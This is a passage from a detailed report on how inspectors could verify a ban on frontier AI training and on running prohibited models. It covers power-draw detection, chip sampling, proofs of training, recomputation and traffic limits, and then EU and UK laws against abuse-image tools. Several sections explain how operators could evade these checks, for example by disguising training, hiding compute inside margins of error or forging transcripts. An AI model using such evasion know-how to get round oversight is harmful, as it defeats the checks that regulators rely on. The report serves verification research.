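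Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training. They fitted a classifier to three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, and the other 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the power dip at each weight update raised detection of that disguise to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a violator would need more chips or more time, and both increase the risk of discovery by other means.

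Longer observation also helps. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but after a full day the detection program had identified 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. The disguise also required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result, although this figure comes from a test on a very small model.

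Some operators will hide the rhythm for lawful reasons. Rapid swings of many megawatts can destabilise a power grid, and *EasyRider* proposes power supplies that use energy storage to spread each change over tens of seconds. A meter outside the building would then record a smooth load. Inspectors could put the meter between the energy storage and the chips, but they would need access to the site.

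### Checking for declared work instead

Inspectors can also check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted activity on one H200: reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle. The detector flags anything that looks different, so inspectors do not have to anticipate every way of disguising banned work.

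The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second recordings of hidden training. It also detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson inserted between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The method depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But when the recordings contained some training, the detector could miss later training and still appear to work normally. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the detector with training they had started themselves. They would also need recordings from several days, because a detector using a reference from one session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

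An alarm from this detector shows only that a computation was undeclared, because the detector responded to scientific computing just as it did to hidden training. This limitation may be acceptable at a site with a few fixed tasks, but a cloud provider with thousands of customers would have to declare and record far more.

### How much training took place

To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors need to know how many operations the chips performed, and power is a poor measure of that. The energy a chip uses for one operation varies with the number format, the values it is multiplying and the voltage. A meter records only the total energy, which could come from a few operations that each used a lot of energy or many that each used little.

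*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much computation an operator could hide in this way on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chips' maximum output in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster format. The researchers demonstrated a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent, about as many operations as a normal training run gets from the same chips, though some of the hidden operations might not be useful for training.

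The limit fell to 5.9 per cent if inspectors could repeat the declared work and had other information about the chips. Power readings are therefore much more useful with recomputation than alone.

### Standard telemetry as a first layer

Nvidia chips already provide the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used, and reading them doesn't slow the work. Under one proposal, publicly funded computing centres would publish counter readings with a description of each job, before any treaty exists. Researchers could use the data to compare classifiers and develop common standards. Switzerland is a suggested starting point. Its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and researchers used it to develop Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data. Other centres could join, and the scheme could later add power meters, network monitoring and cryptographic proofs.

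The centres most likely to volunteer are those nobody suspects. Companies could also cite their voluntary readings as a reason to refuse stricter checks, and they could still forge the readings. The archive would therefore do little to catch violators at first. It would mainly be useful for research, because it would contain labelled data from large clusters and show how often lawful work resembles training.

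### Reinforcement learning

Before each training step in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to problems, and a program or another model scores them. Writing the answers is inference, and scoring them often is too, so much of the run is the same work that chips do when serving paying customers.

*Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) counts the operations for each parameter and token. Generating an answer takes two, scoring it with a model of the same size takes another two, and the training step takes the usual six, or 60 per cent of the total. If the developer trains on only the most useful 40 per cent of the answers, as the paper proposes, the training step's share falls to 2.4 out of 6.4, or 38 per cent.

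The division of time between writing answers and updating the model varies even more, so inspectors cannot rely on a typical proportion. In *History Rhymes* (2025), writing answers took 84 per cent of the time for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49 to 58 per cent. In *TRACE* (2026), updating the model took two-thirds to three-quarters of the time.

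Short recordings could easily miss the weight update. A typical training cycle in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) lasted 413 seconds. The main model took about 300 seconds to generate answers, scoring took 85 and the weight update took 10. A five-second recording at a random moment would miss the update about 96 per cent of the time. Inspectors would need to watch for several minutes and look for the whole sequence, because a company that is only testing a finished model also generates and scores many answers but does not then update the weights.

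Reinforcement learning is not among the workloads listed for any of the classification experiments, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it. Erben and colleagues propose a legal counting rule that includes the operations a model uses to generate answers for its own training. A classifier that labelled those operations as inference would miss 40 to 62 per cent of the total in the example above.

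### What an alarm can justify

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 sites, and 10 of them are training illegally. The classifier flags 95 per cent of violators (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of lawful sites (its specificity). On average, it will flag 9.5 violators and about 500 of the 9,990 lawful sites, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged sites are violators.

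| Sites monitored | Specificity | Violators flagged | Lawful sites flagged | Violators among flagged sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 100 already under suspicion | 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |

The last row assumes that chip records, customs data or informants have narrowed the search to 100 sites that include all 10 violators. An alarm is then much more likely to point to a real violator, even though the classifier is no better than in the first row.

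A second test would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, about 27 per cent of the sites that failed both would be violators. But the errors may well be related. Kimpson and colleagues warn that processing prompts in bulk can produce a rhythm in power use like that of training, as can the chips' own power controls. A lawful site with such a rhythm might repeatedly fail every test based on power.

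Published error rates also come from short recordings of one or a few chips, not whole sites. Kimpson reported a single false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 1,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings across chips and over time before treating a site as suspicious.

A reasonable response to an alarm is to ask the operator for the job logs from those hours and compare them with its declaration. If they don't match, inspectors have grounds for a visit. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent cause.

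A recording could also support a prosecution that rests on other evidence, for example by confirming a witness's account of when a run took place. It would rarely be enough for a conviction by itself, because it does not show whether the operator had a licence or exceeded the compute threshold. Even with 99.9 per cent specificity, a prosecutor who charged every flagged operator in the example would be wrong about half the time.

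## Verifying what a data centre has computed

When a power reading or a job log raises suspicion, inspectors need to find out what the chips computed. They can check this more directly if the operator lets them into the site, but they still cannot rely on what the operator tells them. A state that had trained an illegal model might well admit inspectors, because refusing would look worse. Researchers have therefore designed checks meant to work even when the operator controls the building, the chips and most of the records.

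### Logs, transcripts and samples

Much of the later work builds on the scheme that Shavit published in 2023. It has six steps:

1. Every AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory and logs a cryptographic hash of them.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, called a training transcript. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints saved along the way.
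3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a chip registry, examine them and read the logged hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. Inspectors repeat parts of the recorded training on hardware that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
6. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors use it to work out how many operations the run took and what data it used, and compare the answers with the law.

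A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds only a section of the weights, and that section changes with every update. One section is still enough to identify a run, because it contains millions or billions of numbers. Even if each number were rounded to a single binary digit, there would be far more than 2 to the power of a million possible combinations, so two different runs would practically never produce the same section.

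The chip's firmware, its built-in software, saves the weights at random moments, because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each save. The operator keeps the saved weights and inspectors see only a hash of them, so the log does not reveal the model. If inspectors later ask for the weights, they can detect a substitution because the hash would not match.

Nvidia has used firmware in a similar way to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections, but expects most attacks to leave damage an inspector would notice. The inspector therefore checks the serial number and looks for tampering as well as reading the log. Operators who don't want inspectors in their data centres could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

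### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in an illegal run. Suppose a fraction *f* of the operator's chips hold an incriminating log. A chip chosen at random has no such log with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* chips chosen at random all have none with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

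If 1 per cent of chips hold incriminating logs, inspectors who check 299 chips have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 per cent do, they need to check about 2,995. These numbers are practically the same for an operator with 100,000 chips as for one with a million. But a training run of a given size uses a smaller fraction of a larger operator's chips, so inspectors have to check more of them to find it.

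Shavit's own formula also allows for the length of the run and for chips that happen not to have saved anything. He assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, in which case 95 per cent of chips save at least one in a month. He also assumes that the chips run at peak speed, which is the worst case for inspectors because the run then needs the fewest chips. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days, inspectors would need to make this many checks a year:

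| Size of run in FLOP | Owner with 100,000 H100s | Owner with 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the size in the table. Weights saved before a run reaches the legal limit are not evidence of a violation, so the run must continue well past the limit before enough chips hold incriminating logs. Inspectors can compensate by using half the legal limit in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of checks.

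Shavit calculates that about 232,000 chip checks a year would let inspectors police runs of 10²⁵ operations across a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

A lower limit requires more inspectors. For the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations and a world stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, the same formula gives about 1.7 million checks a year. That would take 1,700 inspectors, six times as many as the nuclear agency had. A determined group of governments could afford this, but they would have to recruit and train the inspectors before the ban took effect.

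The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The registry includes every chip the operator could use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same point about all checks on how chips are used, which cannot rule out training in a secret data centre.
- Inspectors choose the chips at random, and the operator cannot predict the choice or substitute other chips.
- Every chip that could take part in training logs its weights, and tampering leaves visible marks.
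- Inspectors can recognise a false transcript.
- Inspectors sample from all the companies that might be working together. If several each contribute a few chips to one run, an audit of a single company will probably find nothing.

The logging assumption is hard to meet because AI chips also run other programs, such as climate models, which have no neural network weights to save. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to recognise training, so he would exempt some chips from logging at first and press operators to include more over time. Under a ban, an exempt cluster would be the obvious place for an illegal run. Classifiers developed since then could help inspectors monitor the exempt chips.

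### Proofs of training

Inspectors could test a transcript by repeating the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original and require the developer to reveal its data and methods. The result would still not match exactly, because chips differ slightly in how they round numbers and these differences accumulate with each update.

Shavit starts from a method that needs less computation, proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The inspector first checks that the initial weights look random. The inspector then chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier of each pair, and trains it on the recorded data for the recorded number of updates. If the distance between the new weights and the later checkpoint is below a small limit, that segment of training passes. The limit allows for rounding differences and is larger when more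 updates separate the checkpoints.

If a tenth of a transcript's 1,000 segments are false, 29 random checks will find at least one false segment with 95 per cent probability, using about 3 per cent of the computation of the original training. For a lawful run of 5 × 10²³ operations, these checks would take 100 trusted H100s about four days at 40 per cent utilisation. But a single false segment might be enough to connect an innocent history to weights from another run, and 29 random checks would find it only 3 per cent of the time. Jia and colleagues therefore gave a rule of thumb for choosing which segments to check, but later researchers produced false transcripts that passed.

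Jia and colleagues had in mind a forger who wants to claim somebody else's model. A violator would also know more than that forger, because they have the true transcript, and would be willing to spend more, perhaps twice the cost of training, to hide an illegal run. Shavit defines a good test as one that inspectors can run within a set time and that no false transcript can pass unless it took much longer than that to produce. He did not have a method that provably meets this definition.

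He suggests several rules that would make forgery harder. Developers would have to generate the initial weights from a short key using a known program, so that they could not present one long run as several short ones. They would also have to log a hash of their data and settings before they start. They would not yet know when a chip will save its weights or what those weights will be, so they could not prepare a false training history that leads to those weights. Inspectors would keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

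Logging the data in advance leaves a serious gap in verifying reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training material during the run.

The inspectors and the operator also need a computer that both trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how two rivals could share one. The inspectors supply and guard the chips, so they know the machine runs the agreed tests. The operator controls the space around it, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, to keep secrets from getting out. The operator's model and data go in, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order" and list it among the projects governments should start early.

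### Repeating inference

If a ban stopped most training, data centres would mainly run existing models. Inspectors could check this work by recomputation too. The operator would log each prompt and answer, the model used and the random numbers used in choosing the words, and inspectors would regenerate a sample of the answers on trusted chips. If the operator had invented answers to account for chip time spent training a model, the new answers would not match the logged ones. If 1 per cent of the logged answers were false, repeating 299 would again find at least one with 95 per cent probability. Regenerating a few hundred answers takes very little computing, so the main burden is storing the logs.

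An honestly reported answer may also fail to match, because computers round the result of every addition and the order of the additions can vary. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each step rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a language model, a rounding difference occasionally changes one word, which may then change every word after it.

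Researchers are working on two solutions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims to make a repeated computation match the original exactly. Another method, DiFR, allows for some variation in the results and tests whether an answer is still consistent with the declared model. An exact match would be much easier to defend as evidence, because any tolerance for innocent differences also leaves some room for cheating.

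Inspectors would have to store users' conversations and rerun them on a trusted cluster, because the conversations are private. Even if every new answer matched the declared one, this would show only that the declared model produced the declared answers. The operator could have generated them all in half the available time and used the other half for training.

### Accounting for time and memory

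Inspectors can look for undeclared work by subtracting the chip-hours that the declared work needed from the site's total. Baker and colleagues list signs that a declaration is incomplete: the declared jobs appear unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs require, or the pattern of power use doesn't match those jobs. Inspectors can compare the operator's figures with measurements from the same jobs run on trusted chips.

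A small gap between a data centre's capacity and its declared work can hide a violation. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 650,000 of these, the remaining 70,000 are enough for 10²³ operations at 40 per cent utilisation, which is the MIRI draft's limit for further training of an existing model. Repairs and low demand at night could easily leave that many chip-hours unused. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 per cent of a month's chip-hours is enough to train a new model up to the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

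Inspectors who measure a data centre's power use and repeat its declared work can still miss some computation. Kimpson and colleagues put the margin of error at 5.9 per cent of maximum output for Nvidia's A100 chips. If the same margin applied to 100,000 H100s, an operator could hide 10²⁴ operations in about two days, although some of them might be useless for training.

Accounting works much better against a run at the scale of today's leading models. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, that would be at least 4 × 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent utilisation, or 400 times the MIRI limit of 10²⁴. An operator with a million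 chips would have to explain what a tenth of them had been doing for months. With quite crude accounting, inspectors could probably catch somebody trying to build a more powerful model than Astra, but not somebody who went slightly over the limit.

Inspectors can also check whether a data centre is using more memory than its declared work needs. Running a model at 16-bit precision takes about two bytes per weight. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must also store corrections to the weights and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes to run and 1,120 to train, plus working space in both cases. Inspectors could calculate how much memory the declared work leaves free, have the operator fill it with random data, and ask for parts of the data back at unpredictable times. But the free space is hard to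 calculate because a busy inference server stores intermediate results for each user's conversation.

Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a separate secure processor to each AI chip to compare what is in the chip's memory with what the declared job should put there. The processor could also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. MIRI adds that the attached processor could be easier to make than an AI chip, since it has far less work to do, but it would still need protection from tampering.

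### Limits on traffic between machines

Inspectors can also try to prevent large training runs by restricting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections within the group but a very slow connection to everything outside it. The chips can still send text to users, because text takes up little space, but they cannot exchange corrections with other groups quickly enough to train efficiently.

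Suppose 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes each, this is 0.4 megabytes a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second leaves room for the users' prompts. To train a model of 70 billion weights jointly with other groups of chips, the 128 chips would have to send a correction for every weight at each update. At two bytes each, the corrections would total 140 gigabytes and take 39 hours to send under the limit. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite reduced such traffic to about 1/500 of its original volume. The delay would then average nearly five minutes per update, whereas a normal training cluster often completes an update in about a second.

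The traffic limit does not stop a group of chips from training a model by itself. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10²³ operations in 23 days and 10²⁴ in seven and a half months. Regulators could require smaller groups, but each group needs enough memory for the model it runs. A ban with a low threshold would therefore have to combine traffic limits with accounting or recomputation inside each group. Regulators would also have to allow much more traffic for services that produce images or video.

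A traffic limit requires a smaller amount of trusted equipment than recomputation does. Inspectors have to control the group's external connection and make sure nobody adds another, but they do not need to see the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough. They consider traffic limits especially promising, and the arithmetic supports that view if the target is large runs spread over many groups.

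Besides limiting traffic, inspectors can record it with a network tap, which copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. A trusted computer can then check whether the declared job would have produced that data. Taps reveal more than a traffic limit does, including data the operator wants to keep secret, so both sides have to trust them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites work by Cankaya and colleagues, submitted to a 2026 research challenge, on fingerprinting all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust.

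### Combining the checks

Baker and colleagues arrange these checks and several others into six layers. The first uses the AI chips themselves, the next two use separate devices, and the rest rely on people.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log and certify what they have computed | Chips may have flaws that nobody can repair |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
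| Physical sensors | Inspectors measure power and other signals, and repeat some of the work | They need trusted clusters and new sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments gather evidence independently | Other countries cannot easily check it |

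In each layer, inspectors have to establish that the declared work took place as declared, that it complied with the rules, that known clusters did no large undeclared work, and that there are no large hidden clusters. A violator will choose whichever check is easiest to evade. If inspectors would detect 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, a well-informed violator would use a hidden cluster and face a 30 per cent risk of detection, which better checks on declarations would not change.

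Baker and colleagues therefore want each layer to cover all four points, so that it could work alone if the others failed. A violator would have to get past every layer. If each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation and their failures were unrelated, three layers would detect it 88 per cent of the time and six would detect it 98 per cent of the time. The real figures would be lower, because some failures would affect several layers. For instance, network taps and physical sensors both rely on trusted computers to analyse their data.

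The chips' own security features would give inspectors the most complete view, because with every other layer inspectors have to infer from outside what the chips did. Some of the technology already exists. Several chipmakers offer or have announced confidential computing, in which a chip runs only a program that all parties have approved, keeps their data secret and signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with OpenMined and the AI company Anthropic. Developers have also published a limited version of a certificate that links a model to the code and data used to train it.

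These features are not yet secure enough for rival states to rely on. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products for confidential computing and related security functions. Baker and colleagues explain that firmware updates can fix some flaws, but hardware flaws usually last as long as the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

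Separate devices are easier to secure, but operators may fear that the inspectors' equipment will spy on them or sabotage their machines. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, published design. The operator could scan every device to check that it matches the design, and could dismantle a random sample. Both sides would also limit what the devices can transmit.

The six layers are meant for large violations, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. At 40 per cent utilisation, 2,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in two months. A run at the MIRI limit uses a quarter of that amount, so it could fall within the margin of error even if all six layers worked as planned. In July 2025, many of the technologies did not exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them, and the researchers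 expected that violators could evade the technical layers until the technologies had been built and tested. Fithian said in late 2026 that verification tools were still in development and would probably take some time to become solid.

If states had to begin before the tools were ready, they could use more intrusive methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they could show each other everything their chips run or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Verifying that a chip has no power is much easier than verifying what it is computing. But switching the chips off would stop the lawful services that run on them, so states would be much less willing to agree to it.

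### Chips that cannot train

Another approach is to replace existing AI chips with chips that can only run finished models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed this in a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. One of them, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that such a chip would restrict the operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. Manufacturers could also make it run only approved models. Factories would stop producing chips capable of training, and owners would gradually retire the ones they have.

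Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by three of the paper's authors, describes a stricter version in which the manufacturer builds an approved model's design and weights into the chip. Inspectors would then check chip designs and factories instead of monitoring every computation. They would probably also have to take apart some finished chips to check them against the approved design.

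The Canadian company Taalas already makes a chip of this kind. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, with the weights permanently etched into the circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but notes that nobody had published an independent test. The American chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. The HC1 shows that manufacturers can build a model into a chip, but Taalas designed it for speed and low cost, so it does not show that such a chip would withstand a state trying to use it for training.

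Even the HC1 is not completely fixed. It has some ordinary memory, which can hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Regulators might want to allow adapters, because without them the only way to correct a dangerous flaw in the model would be to replace the chips. But they would then have to approve each adapter and monitor the computers that trained it. Taalas says it can manufacture chips for a new version of a model by changing only two layers of the design, but chips that have already been made cannot be updated this way.

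Most chips sold for inference today can do more than inference, so they would not satisfy a ban. MIRI says those from companies such as Groq would probably be inefficient at the first, largest stage of training, if they could do it at all, but a determined state might use them anyway. A truly inference-only chip would have to be designed to prevent training.

Reinforcement learning makes verification harder, because much of the work in each training cycle is inference. A developer could generate and score answers on inference-only chips, then update the model on a small hidden stock of training chips. Restricting the inference-only chips to approved models would help, because the developer's model would no longer match the approved version after its first update. A chip with the weights built in could run an updated model only if the changes were small enough to fit in an adapter.

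Buyers currently have little reason to accept such inflexible hardware. Analysts quoted by Network World expect chips built for one model to suit only stable tasks with very heavy use, because a new model makes the old chips obsolete. The Mint article argues that a pause would remove much of this disadvantage, since no new leading models would appear.

Replacing existing chips with inference-only ones would take years, and inspectors would have to monitor the old chips by the other methods in the meantime. The Mint article also suggests keeping some training-capable chips at internationally governed research sites, for declared and transparent work. Inspectors would still have to use recomputation and accounting at these sites, but the sites would be few and their operators would have agreed to openness from the start.

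## Detecting the prohibited running of a model

Governments that ban AI development may also want to stop people from running certain models, because the weights from illegal or pre-ban training can circulate as files long after the training ends. Running a model takes far less equipment and time than training one, so inspectors have much less to find.

### Why running a model leaves few traces

A model does about two operations per weight for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 70 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Generating seven billion such answers would use as much computation as the MIRI draft allows for a training run. Each answer takes less than a minute, and two H100s have enough memory to hold the model. A model with eight billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and can run on a good gaming graphics card. Many models of both sizes are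 free to download, so the user doesn't have to train anything or deal with the developer.

The largest models are easier to notice. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a cluster that runs it would exceed the 1,280 gigabytes of memory at which the MIRI draft requires registration. But operators often store weights less precisely to save memory, and at half a byte each, the same weights take up 500 gigabytes. A service with millions of users still needs a data centre, which inspectors can find by its size, but they then have to establish which model is running there.

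The available evidence depends mainly on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What an enforcer can see from outside | Who may have other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A public service | Its outputs, advertising and terms of use | App stores, search engines, payment and hosting companies, victims |
| Inside a company | Usually nothing | Employees, the cloud provider, the company's own logs |
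| A private computer | Nothing, unless the user shares the results | Websites and sellers that supplied the weights, and the disk if police seize it |

### Existing bans in the EU and the UK

The European Union and the United Kingdom have banned AI tools that make certain sexual images. These laws are much narrower than a ban on AI development, but they are useful examples because the banned software may look like lawful software.

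*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the EU AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

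The rules differ for suppliers and users. A company may not put a system on the market or into service if its intended purpose is to make the banned material. It also may not supply a system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Users do not break it by producing the material accidentally, or by lawfully using a system that lacks adequate safeguards.

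According to the regulation's recitals, developers may still build the technical ability to generate images, so an inspector who visits during training would have no violation to report under this ban. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer", the legal term for a user, excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so police investigating someone's private use at home have to rely on ordinary criminal law.

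The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further, because section 72 makes it an offence to possess a tool "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, as well as to make, adapt or supply one. The tool can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of weights qualifies. Under this wording, prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner ran the model or planned to. A later official copy of the Act shows that the offence was still not in force in late August 2026.

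A separate offence in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools for making fake intimate images. It applies to makers and suppliers but not to people who only possess such a tool.

| | EU AI Act, Article 5 | UK, section 72 | UK, section 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | Child sexual abuse images | Fake intimate images |
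| Banned acts | Marketing, putting into service, use | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | Making, adapting, supplying, offering |
| Main test | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards; for users, their own purpose | Whether someone made or adapted the tool for this use | Whether a reasonable person would think the tool was for this use |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | Five years in prison | Three years in prison |
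| Status | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The UK also bans the use itself. On 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force the offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult and asking somebody else to create one. Prosecutors can bring these charges whatever software the defendant used, so they don't have to prove what the software was for.

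Under section 72, a person accused of possessing or supplying a tool has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A person accused of possession also has a defence if they prove that somebody sent it to them unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The burden of proof is on the accused, who is more likely than the police to know how the file arrived. An internet company that unknowingly stores a tool for a customer commits no offence if it removes the file promptly on learning what it is. Police can therefore get a copy taken down by notifying the host, even if they never identify the uploader.

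### What a general-purpose model was made for

A model that can draw people realistically has many lawful uses, so its abilities alone don't show why somebody made it. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that section 72 is aimed at offenders who take an ordinary model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, sometimes to sell the result. It is not aimed at AI developers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, discovered a web page linking to adapted models that depicted 128 named victims.

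In a case like that, the seller's own description is strong evidence of purpose. Investigators can also look for the images used in the further training, the program settings, messages to buyers and payments. Much of this evidence is outside the weights file, so police who have only the file may be able to show what the model produces but not whether its owner knew of the adaptation.

Section 99 gives courts an easier test for fake intimate images. The court asks what a reasonable person would think the tool was for, considering all the circumstances. An app's name, its advertisements and a button for removing clothes could be enough, even if the company gave a different purpose in its terms of use. The accused can still defend themselves by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent.

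Under the EU's rule on safeguards, an authority does not have to prove purpose. It can use the system as a customer would, try the requests that users could be expected to make, and record how often the banned material appears. It then has to show that the safeguards were inadequate. The regulation's examples of safeguards include removing harmful training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards are judged by the state of the art and by whether they demonstrably prevent the banned material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

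The number of tests matters because a system may fail, by producing banned material, only occasionally. As in the sampling of chips, 299 independent tests would very probably expose a system that fails in 1 per cent of attempts. If it fails once in 1,000 attempts, 299 tests will miss the problem about 74 per cent of the time, yet 100,000 attempts a day would produce about 100 banned images. Article 5 sets no failure rate at which an outcome becomes "reproducible", so authorities and courts will have to decide how much testing is enough.

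A ban on running powerful general-purpose models could use a similar approach. Regulators would find it hard to prove that somebody made a model to design weapons, since the same knowledge of chemistry helps people develop medicines. They could more easily test whether a service gives dangerous help despite its safeguards. Alternatively, a law could ban running certain named models, or running any model without a licence. Enforcers would then have to prove which model somebody ran, but would not have to prove their purpose.

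### Permission to test

Testing a model can be a crime if the tester produces illegal material. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written while the British bill was before Parliament, explains that the law stopped companies from checking whether their models could generate abuse images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried, so they could not tell whether their safeguards worked.

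The memorandum describes a power for a minister to authorise particular organisations to run such tests. These organisations could examine whether somebody had made or adapted a tool to produce illegal images, or whether an ordinary model could produce them. The minister could set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission, and testers who broke the conditions could face fines. The factsheet confirms that the final act contains such a power, but the power depends on further regulations. The act gives police, the intelligence services and the communications regulator Ofcom separate defences for their own work.

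In the EU, the ban on child sexual abuse material does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. The regulation's recitals say this defence includes legitimate red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave to see whether it complies. A laboratory working in several countries may therefore have to check each country's law. For intimate images of adults, testers can avoid the problem by using pictures of people who have explicitly consented.

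A law against running a particular AI model would need a similar exemption, because inspectors may have to run the banned model to compare its output with that of a suspected service. They would also need a secure place to keep the weights.

### Public services

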